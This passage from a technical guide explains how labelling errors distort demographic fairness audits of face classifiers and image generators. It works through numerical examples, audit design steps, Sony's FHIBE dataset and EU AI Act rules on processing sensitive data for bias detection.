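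Suppose a system's true error rate is 1% for group A and 11% for group B. Each group has 1,000 people, and 100 people in each are labelled as members of the other. The people labelled A are then 900 from A, with nine failures, and 100 from B, with 11, so their error rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The people labelled B have 100 failures, 99 from B and one from A, so their error rate is 10%. The measured gap is therefore eight percentage points, although the true gap is ten.

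The loss is much greater when the worse-served group is small. If a sample has 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the auditor mislabels 10% of each group, then 900 people from each group are labelled B. Half of the people labelled B are therefore really from A.

| Group B's share of the sample | People labelled B who belong to B | Error rate, labelled A | Error rate, labelled B | Measured gap |
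|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 8.0 points |
| 10% | 50% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 4.9 points |
| 1% | 8% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.8 points |

In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (share of those labelled A who belong to A + share of those labelled B who belong to B − 1). An auditor who knows these two shares can divide the measured gap by that factor to recover the true gap. As with the composition formula, the correction also magnifies chance variation. In the last row, it multiplies both the measured gap and its chance variation by about 12.

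Random labelling mistakes make a system look fairer than it is. If an audit with imperfect labels finds a large gap between groups, the real gap is probably at least as large. If it finds almost no gap for a small minority, the reason may be that most of the people labelled as members of that minority were not. Poor labels for one attribute can also make a system's errors seem to come from another. For example, noisy measurements of skin lightness made race look like the cause of a face recogniser's errors.

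### When the labeller and the system make the same mistakes

Labelling mistakes often aren't random. Annotators and gender classifiers both use hair, makeup and face shape, so they are likely to misclassify the same people.

Suppose an auditor tests a gender classifier on 1,000 people who identify as women, and annotators label 50 of them as men. The classifier labels 45 of those 50 as men, along with 10 of the other 950. Its error rate is 5.5% (55 of 1,000) based on how the women identify, but an auditor who relies on the annotators' labels would measure 1.1% (10 of the 950 people labelled as women). The annotators' labels would have given the right rate of 5.5% if the classifier's 55 mistakes had been spread evenly over all the women.

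The 45 women whom both the annotators and the classifier misread are counted as men whom the classifier got right. The other five women whom the annotators misread are counted as men whom the classifier got wrong, although it was right about them. Suppose the audit also includes 1,000 men, all correctly labelled by the annotators, and the classifier misreads ten. The measured error rate for men is 15 in 1,050, or 1.4%. If the developers then improve the classifier so that it recognises all 50 women whom the annotators misread, this rate rises to 60 in 1,050, or 5.7%, so the company's audit result for men gets worse even though its classifier has improved.

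An auditor cannot correct for the effect of labelling error using overall accuracy alone. The auditor would need to know how often the annotators and the system are wrong about the same person, which requires self-reports from at least some of the people in the test.

Classifiers often share mistakes too. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft and Amazon, and an open-source one, on MORPH, a large face dataset. Microsoft's misclassified 440 pictures of African-American men, and all three misclassified 169 of those. The open-source classifier was wrong about only 1.6% of all the pictures of African-American men, so it would have misclassified about seven of the 440 if its errors had been unrelated to Microsoft's. The paper nonetheless treats the 169 shared errors as a sign that the three classifiers are distinct, because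 they are fewer than half of Microsoft's errors.

Doh and colleagues' results show a similar overlap on generated faces. On faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised only 11% of unhappy women, and another classifier, InsightFace, recognised only 29%. An auditor who tested one of these classifiers against labels from the other could easily miss their shared weakness.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

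Most classifiers compute a probability for each answer before they choose one. An auditor can keep these probabilities instead of reducing them to a single label. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen et al., 2019) compares the two approaches in lending, where American lenders often don't know applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses.

The difference matters for faces as well. Suppose a classifier gives each of 500 people a 10% chance of being a woman and each of another 500 a 70% chance, and that these probabilities are accurate. The first set then contains 50 women and the second 350. If a face recogniser fails for 11% of the women and 1% of the men in each set, it fails for 10 people in the first set and 40 in the second.

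With definite labels, the auditor treats everyone in the first set as a man and everyone in the second as a woman. If the auditor uses probabilities instead, each person in the second set counts as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man, and each failure in that set counts as 0.7 of a failure for women and 0.3 of a failure for men.

| | Truth | Definite labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the sample | 40% | 50% | 40% |
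| Error rate for women | 11% | 8% | 7.25% |
| Error rate for men | 1% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Gap | 10 points | 6 points | 3.75 points |

Weighting by probability gives the right composition but an even less accurate gap than definite labels do. It splits the 40 failures in the second set between women and men in proportion to their numbers, when nearly all of them fell on women. Chen and colleagues show that this weighting gives the right gap if, among people with the same probability, the outcome doesn't depend on their group. That could hold for a host who reacts only to how guests look, if the classifier's probabilities capture the same features, but it won't hold if the system fails on women for a reason the probabilities don't reflect.

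The probabilities also have to be accurate, and a classifier's raw probabilities often aren't. When a classifier assigns a group with 90% confidence, it may be right much more or less than 90% of the time. To check this, the auditor needs to know the true group of each person in a sample from the same population.

### Bounds on the gap

An auditor who doesn't want to assume how the failures divide can calculate every gap consistent with the data, much as with unclear faces. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2020), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, developed this approach for audits in which one dataset records the outcomes and another links the available clues to people's groups. They showed that such data usually can't determine the disparity exactly, and explained how to calculate the narrowest range certain to contain it.

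In the example above, all 50 failures could have involved the 400 women, which would make the women's error rate 12.5% and the men's zero. They could also all have involved the 600 men, which would make the women's rate zero and the men's 8.3%. The data alone therefore don't show which group has the higher error rate.

A more confident classifier narrows the range. Suppose it gives 500 people a 2% chance of being women and the other 500 a 98% chance, again accurately, and that the recogniser fails for 11% of women and 1% of men as before. The first set then has six failures and the second has 54. The second set contains only ten men, so at least 44 of its failures must involve women. The auditor can therefore conclude that the error rate for women is between 5.6 and 12 percentage points higher than the rate for men.

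Bounds like these are often too wide to be very useful for race, where classifiers are less certain. But a wide range still shows that any single figure from the same data depends on an assumption, and that collecting some self-reports would be worthwhile.

### A test that allows for wrong labels

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, designed a significance test for face datasets that accounts for the error rate of the classifier labelling the faces. To check whether a dataset is half male, the method first measures the classifier's accuracy on pictures that people have labelled. If the accuracy is 97%, a program replaces a random 3% of the classifier's labels with coin flips, then tests whether the share of men differs significantly from 50%. It repeats this many times and takes the median p-value. The final result is the one that at least two of three statistical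 tests agree on. A related version checks whether two groups, such as men and women, have the same mix of ages or skin types. It swaps some people between the groups and replaces some of the predicted labels with human ones.

The team tested the method on 10,000 generated portraits and 1,500 photographs of celebrities. Three non-experts had labelled all the images for gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, so the ground truth again consisted of perceived attributes. Allowing for classifier error often changed the result. In 135 checks of whether a group's share matched its expected value, the ordinary tests found no significant difference six times, and the method found none 20 times. In 126 comparisons between men and women, the method changed 88 results, nearly always towards finding less of a difference.

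Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison between groups accepts equality rather readily, and explain that they chose this so that frequent false alarms wouldn't put people off using it. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is balanced. Random labelling errors have usually already made the groups look more alike, and the coin flips add to that effect.

The test also handles one-sided errors poorly. Suppose FairFace labels a balanced dataset as 55.2% male because it misclassifies women more often than men, at the rates Lyu and colleagues found. FairFace's overall accuracy is about 93.5%, so the method would replace 6.5% of the labels with random ones, each equally likely to be male or female, and the male share would fall only to 54.9%. With 10,000 pictures, that is still far enough from 50% for the test to wrongly indicate that the dataset favours men.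 The correction in CLEAM would return the correct 50% because it uses separate accuracies for men and women instead of a single average.

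## How to design and report an audit

It is easier to prevent labelling problems in a fairness audit than to correct them afterwards. These steps go in order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones:

1. Name the target attribute.
2. Choose who or what will supply the labels.
3. Write the annotation question, with an "unclear" option.
4. Choose the number and mix of annotators.
5. Keep every annotator's individual answers.
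6. Check automatic labels on a random sample of the audited images.
7. Correct the estimates and give intervals.
8. Test whether the conclusions survive plausible labelling errors.
9. Describe the findings in words that match the labels.

Suppose an auditor has used the prompt "a portrait of a judge" to generate 2,000 portraits and wants to know how often the generator's British users will see a woman.

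### The target attribute and the label source

The target attribute is perceived gender, since the generated judges don't exist. The auditor should write this down before seeing any results, along with the claims that the audit will test. Here, the claims are that the generator shows more men than women, and that it shows a smaller share of women than photographs of the country's real judges do. The same annotators perceived 33% of the judges in those photographs as women.

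If five people each labeled all 2,000 portraits at ten seconds per label, the work would take about 28 hours in total. Many auditors could manage that, but this auditor plans to repeat the audit for every new version of the generator, and therefore runs a gender classifier on all the portraits and asks people to label only a sample.

### Writing the question and choosing annotators

Annotators answer the question, "Judging only by appearance, how would you describe this person?" They can choose "woman", "man" or "unclear", and the form has a box for a description in their own words. Those who choose "unclear" also say whether the picture shows too little to judge or the person's appearance is ambiguous. This separates poor pictures, such as a portrait with the face in shadow, from findings about the generator, such as a portrait of an androgynous judge.

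Examples help annotators apply the same standard, but badly chosen ones can teach them a stereotype. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony's team gave quality checkers several example images for every option, showing people of different skin tones and perceived genders. The team also started with small batches, which exposed misunderstandings early. The auditor of the judges could try out the form on 30 spare portraits.

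A program randomly assigns each portrait in the sample to five annotators from a pool of 40 British adults of various ages and backgrounds. If the same five people labelled everything, one person's unusual standard would affect every portrait. Labelling skin tone would need more annotators, such as the ten from five regions that Schumann and colleagues recommend.

An audit report should describe the people who actually took part, because recruitment may not go as planned. Sony asked its suppliers for annotators who were diverse in age, pronouns and ancestry, but had to accept the suppliers' best effort.

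The auditor saves each answer separately, with the annotator's anonymous number. FHIBE does this too, and includes both answers where a checker disagreed with a subject about something visible, such as hair colour. For the judges, a portrait counts as a woman or a man if at least three of the five annotators chose that answer, and otherwise as unclear.

### How many automatic labels to check

The checked portraits must be a random sample of the ones under audit, because a classifier's accuracy on other pictures may be quite different. The annotators also shouldn't see the classifier's answers. To know the accuracy to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

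n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.03²

portraits, where p is the expected accuracy.

| Expected accuracy | Portraits to check | Portraits to check if only these 2,000 matter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 203 | 185 |
| 90% | 385 | 323 |
| 80% | 683 | 510 |
| No idea (50% is the worst case) | 1,068 | 697 |

The middle column is the right one for conclusions about the generator in general. A check of only 50 portraits would leave a margin of about eight points either way at 90% accuracy. This auditor expects roughly 90% and checks 400, with these results:

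| | Annotators: man | Annotators: woman | Annotators: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: male (312) | 266 | 30 | 16 |
| Classifier: female (88) | 2 | 82 | 4 |

The classifier's labels matched the annotators' for 348 of the 380 clear portraits (92%), including 99% of the men but only 73% of the women. The figure for women has a margin of error of about eight percentage points because the sample contains only 112 women. Reducing that margin to three points would require about 840 women, or a random sample of about 3,000 portraits. An auditor who needs precise error rates for a small group should plan the sample size before generating the images.

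### Correcting the count

The classifier labelled 1,560 of the 2,000 portraits male and 440 (22%) female. In the sample, annotators saw a woman in 30 of the 312 portraits that the classifier labelled male, so there should be about 150 among the 1,560. They also saw a woman in 82 of the 88 labelled female, which suggests about 410 among the 440. The corrected total is 560 women, or 28%. The same method gives 67% men and 5% unclear.

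This is simpler than a correction based on the classifier's accuracy on men and women, and it can account for unclear faces. It works only because the checked portraits came from the audited set.

The 95% interval for the women's share runs from 25% to 31%. It accounts for random variation in which portraits the generator produced and which ones the auditor checked. An interval calculated from the classifier's labels alone would run from 20% to 24%, which is narrower but excludes the corrected figure.

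The 400 human labels alone would also have given an estimate of 28%, with an interval from 24% to 32%. The classifier only narrowed the interval slightly, so the auditor could reasonably have done without it for a single audit of this size.

### Would other labels change the conclusions?

The first claim, that the generator shows more men than women, stands. Even if users saw every unclear portrait as a woman, there would be 1,340 men and 660 women. The result would reverse only if users also saw women in more than a quarter of the portraits that annotators saw as men, which is hard to believe.

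The second claim, that women's share is below the 33% in photographs of real judges, is much weaker. If users saw all the unclear portraits as women, the share would be exactly 33%, before allowing for sampling error. Close votes could also weaken the claim. Suppose 18 of the 268 portraits counted as men in the sample got only three of five votes as men. A different panel might have seen some of them as women, and if it saw all 18 that way, women's share would rise to 32.5%. The auditor should report the 28% and add that the audit doesn't settle whether women are underrepresented compared with real judges.

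### Saying who perceived what

"Women made up 28% of the judges" wrongly suggests that the people in the portraits have a gender. A better sentence would be "We estimate that British annotators would perceive 28% of the portraits as women (95% interval 25% to 31%), 67% as men and 5% as unclear." This version specifies British annotators because annotators elsewhere might answer differently.

The same wording belongs in the title, the tables and the data file's column names, since other people will copy those without reading the methods. "Perceived as" is also wrong for a classifier's output, which is a label. The uncorrected result is that the classifier *labelled* 22% of the portraits female.

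### Testing a face recogniser on real people

If the auditor is testing a face recogniser on 400 volunteers, the target attribute is usually self-reported, and the volunteers can choose their categories freely, as Andrews and colleagues recommend. There are no automatic labels to check, so the auditor can spend the time making sure that each group is large enough. The auditor should still report intervals for the error rates and test whether a gap would remain if a few volunteers were in the wrong group. The report can then omit "perceived" and refer to "people who described themselves as Black".

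The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC (2024), requires a written plan before testing starts. The plan must include the groups, how the tester will collect their labels, the size of gap that matters and the target sample size. The standard also advises against inferring a person's group from the face image, because ethnicity and gender are properties of the person, not the picture. It adds that a lens that distorts the width of a face can create a link between the label and the recogniser's result by affecting both.

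This advice is a recommendation, so a test that does not follow it can still conform, provided the tester documents how the labels and the images might be related. The rule for sex is stricter and allows only self-report or DNA analysis.

The ISO/IEC standard gives auditors a good argument against using a classifier to label the test photographs when a client wants to save money. It is less helpful once the results are in, because it sets no limit on how large a gap is acceptable and gives no guidance on finding the cause. It also excludes age and gender estimation, and its rules are about recognising people, so they don't cover image generators.

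### FHIBE, the fullest attempt at self-report

Sony AI's FHIBE dataset is an example of large-scale self-reporting. Its 1,981 subjects come from 81 countries or areas, and they reported every attribute except ancestry separately for each image. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns partly because people are more likely to share them publicly than their gender identity.

Everyone pictured in Sony's FHIBE dataset gave consent and can withdraw it at any time without losing their payment. If someone withdraws, Sony removes their images and tries to replace them with similar ones. An auditor who uses FHIBE should therefore record the date of their copy, because a later one may contain different people.

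Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and used 10,318 of them. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or not meeting the specifications, and another 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. Checking, legal work and the data platform cost around $450,000 more. The total was about $74 per published image, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

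Annotators still drew the outlines of faces and bodies, marked points such as the corners of the eyes, and labelled head pose and camera distance. These are visible in the image, so asking the subject would have had no advantage.

The detailed labels helped the team look for gaps in performance and their causes. Three face verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". The team traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group, so making models more robust to changes in hairstyle might help more than collecting more pictures of women. CLIP often misgendered people whose hair didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as men with long hair.

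Software that finds people in pictures did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but on people with lighter skin in FACET. One such program showed no significant difference between skin tones in FHIBE images where most of the body was visible. This suggests that hidden body parts explain much of the gap between skin tones, although having fewer images also makes a real difference harder to detect.

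FHIBE has several limits:

- Its groups quickly become tiny. Dividing the images by age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer.
- The youngest subjects are 18, so it can't show whether an age check lets minors through.
- Skin tone is the subject's own choice and not an instrument reading.
- Hutiri and Hoag report that lighter skin tones and older people are underrepresented. The project also excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, and required participants to pass an English test.
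- The pictures are less varied than web images, and many models did better on them, so error rates in ordinary use may be higher.

Fraud is a more awkward problem, because good pay encourages it. The suppliers offered more money for hard-to-recruit subjects, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit a stranger's photographs or misstate their own details. After removing thousands of suspicious images, the team searched by hand for online pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 subjects and found pictures of 14. It removed those 14, but a similar share of the subjects it didn't check, roughly 55 people, may also have pictures online, although that wouldn't prove fraud. If false self-reports are concentrated in the best-paid groups, they will distort an audit's results most for its smallest groups.

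Meta's two Casual Conversations datasets contain more people than FHIBE but fewer kinds of label, and neither has FHIBE's ancestry labels. The first has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities, and the second has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Participants reported their own age and gender, while annotators labelled their skin tone. An auditor comparing age groups might prefer the second dataset because it has more people, but its videos mostly show people indoors, facing the camera.

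### The European ban on inferring race from faces

The EU's AI Act bans systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, such as face images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list doesn't include gender or age, and the ban doesn't cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets. According to the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, such labelling may be necessary to make sure a dataset represents all demographic groups equally.

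An auditor can therefore probably run a race classifier on a lawfully collected set of test photographs, but this conclusion doesn't extend to running it on a shop's customers. Generated portraits should fall outside the ban, since they don't show natural persons.

The exemption is hard to apply to photographs from the web because it depends on whether they were acquired lawfully. The Act separately bans the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases. The European Commission thinks this ban doesn't cover face datasets used to train or test models if nobody identifies the people in them, but data protection law still applies. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. Because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, a company's lawyers may well prefer not to test for racial bias.

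### Sensitive data for bias detection after July 2026

European law generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, including race and ethnic origin, without a specific justification. The AI Act originally provided one for bias detection, but only for providers of high-risk systems. According to IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, a company with a dating app couldn't use it because dating apps aren't in a high-risk category.

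The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July. The article extends the permission to process sensitive data to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The extension does not require them to look for such biases.

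The conditions affect auditors in different ways:

| Condition in Article 4a | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be effective | Easy to argue for self-reported ethnicity, which generated faces don't have |
| Strict security, access controls and pseudonyms | Compatible with keeping individual answers |
| No access for other parties | Makes it hard for outsiders to check the labels |
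| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Makes it hard to repeat the audit on the same people |
| A written record of why the data were necessary | Encourages the auditor to name the target attribute first |

Article 4a mentions only providers and deployers, so a university researcher who is neither would need another legal basis. The ban on access by other parties may also stop a company from handing its labels to an independent auditor. It is less clear whether an auditor who works on the company's own computers counts as another party. The company could at least publish the size and error rate of each group, as long as each group is large enough that no one in it can be identified.

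These restrictions protect people when data on their ethnicity could be misused, and some critics want them to be stronger. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. For auditors, though, the wider permission is a clear improvement, because the earlier rule gave most companies no permission at all.

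### Does all this cost too much?

For generated images, the 400 checked judges needed 2,000 answers, or less than six hours of work at ten seconds each. At £15 an hour, that is about £83. The auditor's own time will cost more, but most of that time would be needed for any audit.

Performance audits are harder for a small company, which may not have the money to recruit participants. Sony paid its suppliers about $156 for each person in the final dataset, and at that price recruiting 400 people would cost about $62,000 before fixed costs. If the company's question concerns adults and fairly large groups, it can use FHIBE for free, including for commercial products. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes developers who gave up checking for bias because they had no responsible way to do it. A limited test on existing data is better than no test, provided the company reports which groups it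 couldn't test.

### When nobody can ask the people pictured

Auditors can't get self-reports for most scraped photographs, or for historical ones whose subjects have died. Perceived labels are not self-reports even in these cases, so an auditor who has only perceived labels can answer fewer questions. The auditor can still find out, for example, how a collection of old newspaper photographs depicts people who look Black.

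Records can sometimes supply demographic attributes. A birth register can give the age of someone in a portrait from 1910, and a census may give their race, although the census taker may have decided it. For scraped images, the auditor might find self-descriptions for some of the people and compare them with the annotators' labels. But people who describe themselves publicly may be unusual, so this comparison gives only a rough estimate of the annotators' error and can't correct for it across the whole collection. Auditors still need volunteers to find out how well a system works for non-binary people.

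### What a small audit should keep

Even a student with one afternoon should name the target attribute, offer an "unclear" option, save the individual answers and write "perceived as", since these steps add almost no work. If a classifier supplies the labels, the student must also check a random sample of them, but a small audit of generated portraits doesn't need a classifier. Three people could label 200 randomly chosen portraits of judges in a combined 100 minutes. If they perceived 28% of the portraits as women, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 34%, which is enough to show that the generator produces more portraits perceived as men than as women.

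The student can leave out the large pool of annotators, as long as the student reports who the three annotators were. But 200 portraits are too few to support a conclusion about a small group. If viewers see 5% of the judges as South Asian, that is ten portraits, and two or three different answers could change the figure by about a quarter.
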